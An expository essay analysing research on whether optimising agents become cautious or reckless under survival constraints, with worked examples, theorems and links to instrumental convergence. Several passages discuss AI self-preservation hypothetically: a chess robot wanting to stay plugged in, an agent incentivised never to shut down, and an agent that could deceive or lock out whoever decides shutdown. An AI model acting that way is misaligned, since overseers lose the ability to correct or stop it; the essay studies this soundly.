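# Emergent Risk Awareness under Survival Constraints: Does Self-Preservation Follow from Optimisation Alone?

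## The question and the terms it needs

Some agents can act only while they have resources left. A company stops trading when it goes bankrupt, and an animal that goes too long without food dies. A survival constraint is a rule that stops an agent for good once its budget, or stock of resources, reaches zero. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, studied how such a rule affects an AI agent whose only task is to collect as much reward as possible. They found that the rule changes which risks the agent takes, although nobody gave the agent an attitude to risk. Their result bears on the older and wider question of whether an agent that optimises something other than its own survival will come to protect its existence just because it optimises.

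Suppose a firm gives a trading program $2,000 and one instruction, to make as much profit as it can. If the account empties, trading ends. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) uses an investor in the same position as one of its motivating cases. The instruction doesn't mention caution or keeping the account open. Will the program protect its money anyway, because an empty account would end its trading?

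### The trading case in two rounds

Suppose the program makes one trade per round and has two to choose from. The steady trade earns $1,000 for certain. The volatile trade earns $5,000 or loses $2,000 with equal probability, so on average it earns $1,500. (The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic short.)

This is a sequential decision problem, because each choice changes the position from which the next one starts. The reward is what a single round adds or subtracts, here the profit or loss on one trade. The return is the sum of the rewards over the whole run, and the program's task is to maximise the expected return. The horizon is the number of rounds that count. Many models also discount later rewards, giving them less weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, a dollar earned next round counts as 90 cents today, and a dollar earned the round after that counts as 81 cents. Discounting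 lets a modeller drop the fixed end date and still get a finite sum.

A policy specifies which trade to make in every round and at every possible budget. Its value function gives the return the agent can expect from each round and budget onward if it follows that policy. The optimal value function gives this return for the best policy. The most important part of it here is the continuation value, which is the return the agent can expect after the current round if it survives that round and then acts optimally.

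Backward induction finds the best policy by starting with the last round, where there are no later rounds to consider, and working back to the first. With a horizon of two rounds, the volatile trade is better in the last round because it is worth $1,500 on average, against $1,000 for the steady trade. A program that reaches the last round with at least $2,000 can therefore expect to gain another $1,500. In the first round, with $2,000 in the account, the volatile trade is again worth $1,500 on average, but half the time it empties the account and the last round never happens. Its total value is $1,500 plus half of the later $1,500, or $2,250. The steady trade is worth $1,000 plus all of the later $1,500, or $2,500. The best policy is to take the steady trade first and the volatile trade second.

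The same step works for any number of rounds. Write b for the budget before a trade, b′ for the budget after it, r for the reward, a for the action and γ for the discount factor. Then

Vₜ(b) = maxₐ { E[r] + γ · E[Vₜ₊₁(b′)] }, with Vₜ(0) = 0.

This is the Bellman equation. The condition on the right is the survival constraint, which gives an empty account no future value. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove by backward induction that their setting always has an optimal policy with a fixed choice for each round and budget, so the agent never needs to randomise.

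The program in this example is risk-neutral, since it counts a dollar lost exactly as much as a dollar gained. It still rejects the trade with the higher expected reward. With the same $2,000 but only one round to play, it would take the volatile trade. Heavy discounting would also lead it to take that trade. If the discount factor is below two-thirds, half the discounted value of future rounds is less than the $500 that the steady trade gives up.

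### Four explanations for one piece of behaviour

Someone who watched the program take the steady trade might say it is trying to survive. That remark could be based on any of four different facts, which writers on the subject often confuse.

The arithmetic above produces an *induced risk attitude*, meaning caution or a readiness to gamble that comes from how future return depends on the budget. Economists usually attribute risk aversion to taste. A person who values the second thousand dollars less than the first will turn down fair bets however far they are from bankruptcy. An induced attitude requires no such taste, and it can reverse when circumstances change. Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, gives perhaps the clearest demonstration. Chen's agent values rewards linearly and stops permanently if it reaches a catastrophic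 state. Near that state, the best policy is to take the safe action when both actions improve the agent's position on average, even though the risky action yields more reward. When both actions worsen its position, the best policy there is to gamble, although the agent's objective is the same.

*Instrumental self-preservation* means protecting one's own continuation only because it serves some other objective. In the trading example it coincides with the induced caution, since the steady trade keeps the account open and the open account earns money. But either can occur without the other. An agent might protect itself in ways that involve no gamble, such as storing spare copies of its data, and an induced attitude can also be a willingness to stake the whole run on a quick gain. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, warns against picturing instrumental goals as urges. Most people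 file a tax return because not filing it would cause trouble for everything else they care about, not because they have a drive to do so.

*Terminal self-preservation* means valuing one's continuation for its own sake. Altman (2026), in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, expresses the contrast with the instrumental kind in two formulas. An agent with instrumental self-preservation maximises the expected value of Σ γᵗrₜ, the discounted sum of its rewards. An agent with terminal self-preservation maximises the expected value of Σ γᵗ·1[alive at t], in which each round of existence scores one point and nothing else counts. Altman points out that the two can behave alike in most environments. They differ when shutting down earns more than continuing. Suppose a competitor would pay the firm $10,000 to have the account closed today, when two more rounds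 of trading would bring an expected $2,500. A program that maximises return would close the account, while one that maximises time in operation would refuse.

One kind can also turn into the other by mistake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends (2025)* describes an agent whose human ultimately wants it to shut down. Steps towards shutdown are useful for that goal, but an agent that confuses usefulness with reward collects a little reward for each step. It can keep collecting only while it is running, so it has an incentive never to shut down.

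The last explanation, *selection*, involves no planning. Suppose a thousand trading programs have fixed habits and $2,000 each. Half always make the steady trade and half always make the volatile one. After one round, about 250 of the volatile traders are bankrupt, and two-thirds of the programs still running are steady ones. Caution has become more common, although no program considered its future and the volatile group earned more per head. Bostrom writes that an evolved creature can be expected to have motives about food, injury and predators, whereas an artificial mind need not care about any of these. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, adds that evolution and markets put pressure only on weaknesses that some competitor is already exploiting, while a system that examines its own design can also repair weaknesses that nobody has found yet. Showing that selection produced a cautious population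 requires a record of which members dropped out, which an analysis of a single agent's objective cannot provide.

### Ruin and shutdown

Termination is any permanent end of an agent's run. It is called ruin when the agent exhausts its budget and shutdown when someone decides to end the run. The trading program faces ruin. The standard example of shutdown is a chess robot. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) uses it to answer the claim that people can always unplug a dangerous machine. A robot that maximises games won would acquire the subgoal of staying plugged in, because it can't win games once unplugged.

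In some models people end the process, but the mathematics is still that of ruin, because the stopping rule is fixed from the outset and the agent can affect when it applies only through the rewards it collects. The case that first motivated Riou and colleagues was a clinical trial that stops once the patients' cumulative results fall to a threshold, which an ethics committee might choose beforehand. Jarne Ornia and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant whose user ends the conversation when accumulated satisfaction drops below zero. An agent facing shutdown may also be able to persuade, deceive or lock out the person who decides, which is impossible in these models, and it may have reason to think that this person knows something it does not. Jarne Ornia and colleagues suggest viewing exhausted resources as an "implicit interruption" of the agent. The comparison is fair with respect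 to lost future reward, but it leaves open how an agent would treat the person who decides.

### Where the question comes from

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that a system pursuing even a harmless goal would tend to protect itself, acquire resources and keep its goals from being changed. Bostrom (2012) turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate goals, such as survival, help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Both arguments were verbal, with no budget, horizon or set of probabilities from which a reader could calculate when the tendency would appear and how strong it would be.

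The mathematics of ruin developed separately, out of bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, or arms, and learns from experience which pays best. *Open Problem* (Perotto, Bourgais and colleagues, 2019) proposed a version called the survival bandit, in which an arm can lose money as well as make it and the agent drops out when its budget is gone. The stated goal was to maximise rewards *while* minimising the probability of ruin. Caution in such an agent would be expected, because survival was part of its objective.

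Riou and colleagues took up the open problem, keeping cumulative reward as the only goal and treating the stopping rule as part of the environment. They observed that the early rounds then become critical. In an ordinary bandit problem, the agent can experiment at the start and exploit what it has learned later, but with a small budget, early experimentation may end the run before the agent benefits from what it has learned.

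The 2025 paper by Jarne Ornia and colleagues, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, removes the learning as well. Its agent knows the odds of every action from the start and only has to plan, so ignorance of the odds cannot explain any caution it shows. The paper also connected the survival bandit to work on shutdown and self-preservation by discussing them together.

### What "alone" could mean

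Whether self-preservation follows from optimisation alone depends on how much the last word is supposed to exclude.

On the weak reading, the objective includes only return, the agent has information about a survival constraint, and nothing else is added. "Alone" then rules out a preference for safety, a bonus for staying in operation and a penalty for ruin. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call their objective "ostensibly risk neutral" for this reason. The best policy still depends a good deal on the environment. If the firm let its program trade on credit after a loss, the best policy would be to make the volatile trade in both rounds, with an expected return of $3,000. A program without the information that an empty account ends trading would also choose that policy. The weak reading also assumes that the agent plans far enough ahead and can gain something by continuing.

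On the strong reading, these particulars don't matter and the result holds for almost any objective in almost any setting. Omohundro wrote that sufficiently advanced systems "of any design" will have certain drives unless somebody explicitly counteracts them, and said in 2008 that he did not care what the goal was. Bostrom is more guarded. He says that agents with a wide range of goals, in a wide range of situations, would care about their survival "to some degree". He also requires a goal that extends some way into the future, and notes that software able to copy itself may have little reason to preserve any particular copy. Gallow challenges even this version in *Instrumental Divergence*, using decision theory to test it on agents whose desires are drawn at random. The analysis found certain biases in what these agents choose, but none towards survival. *The Veto Variable (2026)*, whose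 own argument relies on instrumental convergence, acknowledges that on Gallow's analysis the odds that such an agent promotes its own survival are no better than even.

The weak reading can be settled by calculation. Given the rewards, probabilities, budget and horizon, we can use backward induction to work out what an optimal agent does, which is sometimes to protect itself and sometimes to bet everything. The strong reading also requires an account of which goals and environments real agents are likely to have.

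## How a survival constraint makes an agent cautious

Jarne Ornia and colleagues do this kind of calculation for a whole class of problems. To keep the answer clear, they use a simple model with a finite number of outcomes and rounds and only one resource, the budget.

### The model

In the model, the agent picks one of several actions, each with its own probabilities over a common set of outcomes, and then one outcome Y occurs. The principal, the person or body on whose behalf the agent acts, provides a reward function R that gives each outcome a number. These rewards have to measure something real, such as money or energy, because they also determine how long the agent lasts. Outcomes with a reward of zero or more count as *desired*, since they can't shrink the budget, and all others count as *undesired*.

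After each round the budget changes by the reward, except that it can't go below zero:

bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + max(−bₜ₋₁, R(Y)).

An agent with a budget of 10 that receives a reward of −100 ends the round with 0, not −90. The stopping rule is the survival constraint from the trading case.

The other 90 therefore doesn't count against the agent. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call this limited liability, after the legal rule that shareholders can lose no more than they put into a company. They build it in with a clipped reward, R̃(Y, b), which is the larger of R(Y) and −b while the budget b is positive, and zero once the budget is gone. Ruin can cut a run short, so its length is random, but because the agent collects zeros after ruin, its clipped rewards can still be added up over all T rounds. The agent maximises the expected value of that sum, without discounting.

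The version of the survival bandit that Riou and colleagues studied earlier has no such cap, so the final loss counts in full. This hardly matters there, because every reward lies between −1 and 1 and the budget can't fall a full unit below zero. In the 2025 model, one bad outcome can be many times the size of the budget, and when it is, the cap matters a great deal.

With clipped rewards, the Bellman equation of the trading case becomes

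Vₜ(b) = maxₐ { E[R̃(Yₐ, b)] + Σ P(b′ | b, a) · Vₜ₊₁(b′) },

where the sum runs over positive budgets b′ only. The first term is the immediate reward with the worst losses cut off, and it favours gambles. The second is the continuation value weighted by the probability of still being there to collect it, and it favours safety. Every result in the paper comes from comparing the two.

### What the paper means by caution

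Jarne Ornia and colleagues define three kinds of preference by the action an agent picks at a given budget and time. An agent has *risk-neutral preferences* if it picks the action with the highest expected reward, before any clipping. It has *survival preferences* if it picks the action most likely to keep it alive, either through the present round (short-term) or to the end of the run (long-term). It has *risk-seeking preferences* if it picks the action that looks best when every undesired outcome counts as zero.

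The paper acknowledges in a remark that its definitions differ from the textbook ones. Economists define risk aversion by the shape of a utility function, the curve that relates an amount of money to how much a person values it. A risk-averse person's curve flattens as the amount grows. The paper's labels don't refer to such a curve, and they can overlap. An agent that chooses an action with both the highest average and the largest upside is risk-neutral and risk-seeking at once, so the label "risk-seeking" alone isn't evidence of odd behavior.

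Bandit researchers who want a cautious agent normally write caution into its objective. Riou and colleagues list several ways to do this, such as ranking arms by a mix of mean and variance instead of by the mean alone. The 2025 model does not write caution into the agent's objective.

### A case with nothing but caution in it

An agent has a budget of 1. Its safe action always gains 1. Its risky action gains 3 with probability 0.9 and loses 1 otherwise, for an average gain of 2.6. Budgets here are always whole numbers and no loss exceeds 1, so the cap on losses never applies and the example isolates the pull towards safety.

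Backward induction gives the following expected returns for the two first moves at budget 1, assuming the best play afterwards.

| Rounds left | Safe first | Risky first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.60 |
| 2 | 3.60 | 4.94 |
| 3 | 6.20 | 7.28 |
| 4 | 8.77 | 9.62 |
| 5 | 11.35 | 11.96 |
| 6 | 13.92 | 14.30 |
| 7 | 16.50 | 16.64 |
| 8 | 19.07 | 18.98 |

The agent gambles with seven rounds left but takes the safe payment with eight. Taking the safe payment gives up 1.6 in expected reward now, while gambling loses, on average, a tenth of the expected reward from later rounds. With seven rounds left, the six that follow are worth about 15.60 to an agent that has just won, and a tenth of that is 1.56, slightly too little to justify playing safe. With eight rounds left, that tenth rises to 1.82. The safe agent also starts the next round with 2 instead of 4, which lowers its expected future reward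 by 0.13, so the safe payment comes out ahead by 0.09.

After one safe round the budget is 2, so a single loss is no longer fatal and the agent returns to the risky action. With a budget of 2 or more it always takes that action, however long the run. With a budget of 1 it plays safe while eight or more rounds remain, so it faces no risk of ruin until the last seven. This protection lowers the expected total only slightly. An unconstrained agent would average 2.6 per round, and the expected total of a constrained agent that starts with 1 is at most about 1.8 below the unconstrained total, regardless of the number of rounds.

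By the paper's definitions, the agent follows survival preferences with eight rounds left but is both risk-neutral and risk-seeking with seven left, even though only the number of remaining rounds has changed.

### Budget plus continuation value

There is a neater way to see what the agent is doing. A clipped reward is just the change in the budget, b′ − b. Put that into the Bellman equation, move b to the other side, and it reads

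b + Vₜ(b) = maxₐ E[b′ + Vₜ₊₁(b′)].

In each round, the agent maximises the expected sum of its next budget and what it can still earn from there. Over the whole run, this amounts to maximising the expected final budget, with a ruined agent's budget counted as zero.

That quantity drops sharply when the budget reaches zero, because the agent loses the last of its budget and all its future rewards at once. This drop makes the agent careful. The quantity also has a floor at zero, which limits the agent's losses and so makes gambles more attractive. In the last round, the agent has no future rewards to lose, so the drop disappears but the floor remains. This causes the gambling that Jarne Ornia and colleagues describe in their Theorem 3.

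In the case just worked, with seven rounds still to come, the quantity is 0 at a budget of 0. It is 17.64 at a budget of 1, then 20.07, 21.19 and 22.20 at budgets of 2, 3 and 4. The first unit of budget is worth more than seventeen times as much as the fourth. At budget 1 with eight rounds left, the safe action leads to 20.07 for certain, while the risky one leads to 22.20 nine times in ten and to nothing otherwise, an average of 19.98. (Subtract the starting budget of 1 and these are the last two figures in the table.)

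Plotted on a graph, those values would look like the utility function of a risk-averse person. But the curve changes every round and becomes a straight line by the last round.

Chen works out this curvature account in the most detail, using a model with discounting and no cap on losses. In the main example, the safe action moves the agent one step away from catastrophe. The risky action moves it 24 steps away with probability 0.65 and 30 steps closer otherwise, an average gain of 5.1 steps. As in the small case, the agent still takes the safe action in exactly those positions where one loss would be fatal, here the 30 nearest to catastrophe, and takes the risky action further away.

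In the thirty positions where Chen's agent plays safe, its value function is *convex*, meaning that it gets steeper with distance from catastrophe. Chen attributes this shape to discounting, since each safe step brings the profitable region one round closer and the last few steps before it add the most value. A convex utility function usually implies risk-seeking, but this agent is cautious because a losing gamble would take it out of the convex region and into catastrophe. The local curvature of a value function can therefore mislead, because the agent's choice depends on the function's value where a win would land and where a loss would land.

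Chen also measures "loss sensitivity", the ratio of the value a loss takes away to the value a win adds. Far from catastrophe, this ratio settles at about 2.23 in the main example, close to the 2.25 often quoted for human loss aversion, and it stays above 1 even if wins and losses are the same size. Chen does not claim to explain human behaviour. Far from catastrophe, both values shrink towards zero, and the agent takes the risky action every time even though the ratio is above 2.

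### With enough in reserve, the constraint stops mattering

The first general result in the 2025 paper, Lemma 1, is that for every round there is a budget above which the agent picks the action with the highest expected reward.

The proof works backwards from the last round. There, an agent whose budget exceeds the largest possible loss has no outcomes to clip, so it compares plain expected rewards, and its value is the same at every budget above that threshold. One round earlier, an agent with more than twice the largest loss will still be above the threshold in the last round whatever it does now, so it again compares only immediate expected rewards. Each earlier round raises the threshold by the largest possible loss. Riou and colleagues had already noticed the idea in their own setting, where an agent that never loses more than 1 per round can't go broke if its budget is larger than the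 number of rounds.

The thresholds from the proof are much higher than necessary. They are based on the largest reward of either sign, which is 3 in the small case, so with eight rounds left they only guarantee risk-neutral choice from a budget of 24, whereas the agent in fact stops being cautious at 2. For the question of self-preservation, the exact thresholds matter less than the lemma's general result that an optimiser takes no special care of its budget when that budget is large relative to the losses it could suffer.

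### The two theorems on caution

Theorem 1 deals with poor agents and short-term survival. Suppose one action is at least as safe as any other at every budget, and that at low budgets it beats every alternative by at least β in the probability of surviving the round. Write ε for the largest expected reward the agent gives up by choosing it, and V̄ and V̲ for the highest and lowest continuation values that a surviving agent could have next round. Then the agent takes the safest action if

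β ≥ (ε + V̄ − V̲) / V̄.

The proof assumes the worst case for the safe action, in which it leads to the worst continuation, V̲, and the alternative leads to the best, V̄, whenever the agent survives. If the safe action is still better in this case, it is also better under the true values. Rearranging the worst-case comparison gives the condition.

The definitions above correct two errors in the printed theorem. Both are easy to fix, and the corrected theorem is true. First, the printed theorem defines the reward gap as the expected reward of the safe action minus that of the alternative, but the proof needs the reverse. With two rounds left in the small case, the printed condition holds and so implies that the agent should play safe, even though the safe action is worth 3.60 and the gamble 4.94. Second, the lowest continuation value, V̲, must be taken over positive budgets only. If a budget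 of zero is included, V̲ is zero, the right-hand side is at least 1 whenever the safe action has a lower expected reward than the alternative, and hardly any real choice could satisfy the condition.

Theorem 1 is also rather weak. In the small case, β is 0.1 and ε is 1.6, and for long runs the gap between the best and worst continuation is about 1.78. The condition then requires a V̄ of nearly 34, which takes thirteen further rounds to reach. Theorem 1 therefore guarantees caution only when at least fourteen rounds are left, although the agent is already cautious with eight left. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so we can't infer what the agent will do when it isn't met.

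Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude more broadly from the theorem that, over a long enough horizon, even a tiny advantage in survival will decide the choice. They reason that V̄ grows with every added round while the gap between V̄ and V̲ need not, so the right-hand side shrinks towards zero. They mention only in passing that the agent must be able to escape from low budgets in a few steps, a condition that deserves more weight. The small case meets it because one safe payment, which never fails, lifts the agent out of danger.

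If the safe action instead pays 1 with probability 0.95 and loses 1 otherwise, an agent with a budget of 1 faces at least a 5% chance of ruin whatever it does. The poor agent can now expect to earn less than the rich agent by a fraction of all future reward, so the gap between V̄ and V̲ grows along with V̄. The right-hand side of the condition never falls as low as 0.05, the difference between the safer action's survival probability of 0.95 and the gamble's 0.9, so the condition fails at every horizon. The agent will still choose the safer action when the horizon is long, but this doesn't follow from Theorem 1.

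Environments in which no policy can guarantee survival are common. Riou and colleagues point out that when every arm returns either +1 or −1 and none is certain to win, any policy has some chance of losing round after round until the budget is gone. A long horizon gives the agent more reason to protect itself, but even a careful agent cannot eliminate this risk.

Theorem 2 concerns survival to the end of the run. Its proof rests on a simple observation: an agent that goes bankrupt has lost exactly its starting budget b, by whatever route it got there. Its expected return therefore splits into what it earns in the runs it survives, weighted by their probability, minus b times the probability of ruin. The action with the best long-term survival is the better choice if b times its advantage in survival probability is at least as large as the survival-weighted return it gives up. (The printed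 sign needs the same reversal as in Theorem 1.)

This version gives exactly the right answer in the small case. With seven rounds left, playing safe raises the probability of surviving to the end from about 90% to 99%. At a budget of 1, that gain is worth 0.09, but playing safe lowers survival-weighted return by 0.23, so the agent gambles. With eight rounds left, playing safe no longer lowers that return, so the agent plays safe. However, applying the condition requires knowing what each action earns in the runs where the agent survives, and working that out means solving most of the problem first. Theorem 2 is therefore more useful for explaining a cautious choice than for predicting one. Theorem 1 requires less information but is less precise.

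### The assistant and the impatient user

The paper's running example is an AI assistant whose budget is its user's accumulated satisfaction. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer, or give a deeply detailed one, which the paper calls extreme. A satisfied user adds 10 to the budget, a neutral one adds 1, a dissatisfied one subtracts 20, and a very dissatisfied one subtracts 100.

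| Answer | Possible results | Expected reward | Clipped, at budget 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for detail | neutral for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate | satisfied 90%, dissatisfied 10% | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme | satisfied 95%, very dissatisfied 5% | 4.5 | 9 |

Without a survival constraint, the moderate answer is clearly best. With the constraint, a satisfaction level of 10 and one round left, the extreme answer is better. The floor under losses means the assistant can lose at most 10 if the user is displeased, so a loss of 100 is no worse for it than a loss of 20, and the extreme answer is less likely to displease the user.

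Over a long conversation, the drop at zero dominates the assistant's choice. Jarne Ornia and colleagues solve the example by backward induction and find that somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds, the assistant stops giving the extreme answer at low budgets. Instead, it repeatedly asks for more detail, which builds up satisfaction one point at a time. Once satisfaction is above 20, a single moderate answer can no longer end the conversation, and the assistant eventually switches to moderate answers, in line with Lemma 1. The same objective therefore produces three different behaviours, depending on how long the conversation should last and how well it has gone so far.

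The shift to caution takes more than a hundred rounds, when eight were enough before, mostly because getting out of danger is slow. An assistant that starts with 10 points has to ask for detail eleven times to get past 20, and each request gives up 6 points of expected reward compared with a moderate answer. That sacrifice is worthwhile only if many rounds remain afterwards. The paper presents the shift as what Theorems 1 and 2 predict. This is right about the direction, but the repaired Theorem 1 can't explain the timing. An assistant with a single point of satisfaction needs twenty requests to reach safety, which gives up 120 points of expected reward. Its 5% survival advantage has to outweigh that loss before the theorem can guarantee caution, which takes well over 300 further rounds at about 7 points each, far more than the assistant needs to turn cautious in practice.

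This caution leaves the principal worse off. Jarne Ornia and colleagues measure the loss as the agent's expected earnings minus what the action with the best average payoff would earn if ruin were impossible. For the assistant, the loss grows as the conversation gets longer, and it is largest when the starting budget is low. The average loss per round shrinks as the budget grows, because an assistant with a larger budget can give the moderate answer most of the time.

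To check that the pattern doesn't depend on a hand-picked example, the paper also tests a randomly generated problem with ten actions and rewards from −20 to 20. The best action averages 8.11 per round. At low budgets, the agent again does worse than that average over long horizons, because it keeps choosing actions that earn less but let it survive more often. Over very short horizons it does better than the average, which is possible only because it doesn't bear its losses in full.

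## How the same constraint makes an agent gamble

An agent that can lose no more than its budget benefits whenever it takes a gamble it couldn't afford to lose. For an action with outcome Y and a budget b, the benefit is the last term in

E[R̃(Y, b)] = E[R(Y)] + E[max(0, −R(Y) − b)].

This term is the expected loss beyond the budget, which the agent does not bear because its liability is limited. The term is never negative, so the cap on losses can raise an action's value to the agent but never lower it. It is zero when the budget covers even the worst loss, and otherwise it shrinks as the budget grows. In the last round, there is no continuation value to offset it.

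Jarne Ornia and colleagues isolate the effect in a coin game. A player starts with $1 and picks one of two coins each round. The silver coin always pays $1. The gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability, so it pays nothing on average. A player who had to cover every loss would have no reason to choose gold, since it is riskier and pays less on average. But a player with $1 and one round left can lose only that dollar. For that player, gold either wins $10 or loses $1, an average gain of $4.50, compared with $1 from silver.

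### The coin game worked backwards

The calculation is easiest in terms of final wealth, which is the budget at the end of the run. A ruined player's final wealth counts as zero.

With one round left and a budget b of 10 or less, silver leaves the player with b + 1 and gold with an average of (b + 10)/2. At a budget of 1, gold averages 5.5 and silver gives 2. Both give 9 at a budget of 8, so the player gambles on gold below that budget and takes silver's dollar above it.

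Now go back to a player with $1 and three rounds left. If it takes silver, it has $2 with two rounds to go, and the best it can do from there is one more silver and one gold, in either order. That leaves $13 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 6.5. If it flips gold and wins, it has $11 with two rounds to go. Two silvers would bring it to $13. Another gold flip gives $21 or $1, and the last round turns these into 22 and an expected 5.5, for an average of 13.75. Since the player reaches $11 only half the time, gold first is worth 6.875. It beats silver by 0.375. (The appendix to the paper has the same figures, in answers from language models that Jarne Ornia and colleagues asked to play the game.)

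Repeating the step for longer runs gives these values at a budget of 1.

| Rounds left | Silver first | Gold first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 5.50 |
| 2 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 3 | 6.50 | 6.88 |
| 4 | 7.25 | 7.25 |
| 5 | 7.63 | 7.72 |
| 6 | 8.06 | 8.06 |
| 7 | 8.50 | 8.50 |
| 8 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| 9 | 10.00 | 9.50 |
| 10 | 11.00 | 10.00 |

The ties occur because a player who starts with silver in those cases often gambles later anyway, and the order makes no difference. With nine or more rounds, silver is strictly better. With ten rounds, for example, choosing silver every time brings the player to $11 for certain. A gold flip followed by nine silvers brings the player to $20 half the time, for an expected value of $10.

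The three-round case shows that an optimiser does not always protect its existence. The player could survive all three rounds for certain by taking silver every time, but its best policy leads to ruin with probability five-eighths. Half the time, ruin comes in the first round, with two profitable rounds still to play.

A longer horizon sometimes only postpones the gamble. A player with $1 and twelve rounds takes silver ten times, which brings it to $11, and then, for the reason given above, flips gold with two rounds left. If it loses, it is back to $1 and can gamble again with very little at stake. With sixteen or more rounds, it never flips gold, because by the time the end is near it has too much to lose.

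### Theorem 3 and Proposition 3

The general result on gambling concerns an agent so poor that any loss would ruin it. In the coin game that means a budget of 10 or less. Call the average reward of an action, with every undesired outcome counted as zero, its upside. Write U(a) for the upside of action a and p(a) for the probability that it produces a desired outcome, and let ā be the action with the largest upside. As in Theorem 1, V̄ and V̲ are the highest and lowest continuation values. Theorem 3 states that the agent picks ā if, for every other action a,

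U(ā) − U(a) ≥ V̄ · p(a) − V̲ · p(ā) + b.

The left-hand side is the gamble's extra upside, and the right-hand side is the most the agent could lose by taking it. The right-hand side uses the same worst-case comparison as Theorem 1, this time against the gamble, and adds the whole budget as the largest possible difference in what the agent loses through ruin.

In the last round both continuation values are zero, so the condition reduces to the extra upside being at least as large as the budget. If one action has a larger upside than the rest, an agent with a low enough budget always meets this condition. Jarne Ornia and colleagues therefore conclude that an agent with a low enough budget will always be risk-seeking at the end.

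The theorem's condition for a gamble, like the one in Theorem 1, is sufficient but not necessary. Gold has an upside of 5 and silver an upside of 1, so with one round left the theorem guarantees a gold flip only up to a budget of 4, although the true switch is at 8. With three rounds left, it guarantees nothing at a budget of 1. The highest continuation value is then 5 and the lowest is 2, so the right-hand side of the condition is 5 − 1 + 1 = 5, while the left-hand side is 4. The player still flips gold, even though the condition isn't met.

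Jarne Ornia and colleagues summarize their theorems in two ways that don't agree. After Theorem 3, they write that large budgets and long horizons encourage risk aversion. Their Lemma 1 contradicts the part about large budgets, since an agent with a large enough budget takes the action with the best average. In their closing discussion, they correctly link a low budget to caution when the horizon is long and to gambling when it is short.

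According to Proposition 3, the cap makes the optimal value function decrease with the budget close enough to the end. In the last round of the coin game, an agent with $1 can expect to gain another $4.50, one with $4 can expect $3, and one with $8 or more can expect $1. A richer agent can expect less because it would have to pay more of any loss. In the small case used earlier to illustrate caution, a second unit of budget instead raised the expected further return when seven rounds were left.

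This doesn't give an agent a reason to discard money. The value function counts only future return, and expected final wealth still rises with the budget, from $5.50 with a budget of $1 to $9 with $8. Each extra dollar adds 50 cents to the expected final wealth of a player about to flip gold, because the player would lose that dollar half the time.

The proof establishes the proposition only for the last round, and only if "decreasing" includes "staying level". Jarne Ornia and colleagues say that whether the pattern holds in earlier rounds depends on the problem. In the coin game, it already fails with two rounds left. Expected further return falls from 5 at a budget of $1 to 2 at $8, stays at 2 up to $10, and then rises to 2.75 at $11, the smallest budget that allows a second gamble after a loss.

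### Is the threat of termination to blame?

One could object that all of this gambling comes from a bookkeeping rule, not from pressure to survive. The rule ignores any loss that would take the agent below zero. On this view, an agent that faced the full consequences of ruin would leave the gold coin alone.

We can check this directly in the game by separating two rules that the 2025 model's survival constraint combines. One rule ends the run when the budget reaches zero, and the other caps the loss. The table gives expected final wealth under each combination of these rules for a player with $1 and three rounds left. Final wealth can be negative when losses count in full, and a player who continues after a capped loss starts the next round from zero.

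| Rules | Silver first | Gold first |
|---|---|---|
| Run ends at zero, losses capped | 6.50 | 6.88 |
| Run ends at zero, losses counted in full | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| Run continues, losses capped | 9.00 | 10.88 |
| Run continues, losses counted in full | 4.00 | 3.00 |

If losses count in full, the player takes silver at every budget and horizon, whether or not the run can end, because silver earns a dollar more on average and never endangers the run. If losses are capped, gold is better here, and its lead grows from 0.38 to 1.88 when the player can continue after going broke. The threat of termination therefore restrains the gambling. When losses count in full, it also puts gold two dollars behind silver instead of one.

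So the objection is right about the cause. It doesn't follow that the result is an accident of bookkeeping, because the two rules often come together in practice. A company's bankruptcy ends its business and also limits what its owners have to pay. A trading program rewarded according to its account balance has a capped loss if the balance can't fall below zero, whatever debts the firm is left with. To predict what such a program will do, we need to find out whether its objective includes those debts. (The firm that has to pay them has a different problem.)

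Nor is the cap the only possible source of gambling, since Chen's agent sometimes gambles near catastrophe without one.

### Budget, horizon and available actions

The same survival constraint can make an agent gamble or play safe, depending on its situation. In the coin game, an agent with $1 and one round left gambles. With $9 and one round left, or $1 and ten rounds left, it plays safe.

Whether an agent gambles depends just as much on the available actions. Suppose the gold coin won or lost $3 instead of $10. With $1 and one round left, gold would then be worth (1 + 3)/2 = 2, the same as silver, and if gold won or lost less than $3, the player would prefer silver. A poor agent will gamble only if the possible win is large enough to make up for the gamble's lower average payoff, and many settings offer no such gamble.

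We can't predict whether an agent will be cautious or gamble just from knowing that it is about to run out of resources. Both its strongest caution and its most reckless gambles occur at low budgets. Its choice depends on how much it expects to earn later and whether it would bear the full loss.

### Owners, creditors and betting for resurrection

Economists studied capped losses long before anyone applied the idea to AI agents. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, gave an early account of how debt leads a company's owners to take excessive risks. Suppose a company has assets of $110 and owes $100. A safe project would raise the assets to $112. A risky one would leave them at $150 or $50 with equal probability, an average of $100. The owners keep whatever remains after the debt is paid, so they would get $12 from the safe project and an average of $25 from the risky one. The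 creditors would get their full $100 from the safe project but an average of only $75 from the risky one. Choosing the risky project therefore gains the owners $13 on average and costs the creditors $25, a net loss of $12.

This situation is like the last round of the coin game. The budget is the owners' $10 of equity, and the creditors bear any loss beyond it. Economists call this kind of gamble risk-shifting. They also describe equity as a call option on the company's assets, because the owners can keep the assets by paying off the debt or give them up if they are worth less than the debt. Like other options, equity is worth more when the underlying assets are more volatile.

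Creditors can anticipate this and charge more for a loan or attach conditions to it. A company that expects to borrow again also has a reputation to protect. The player in the coin game doesn't deal with anyone like a creditor.

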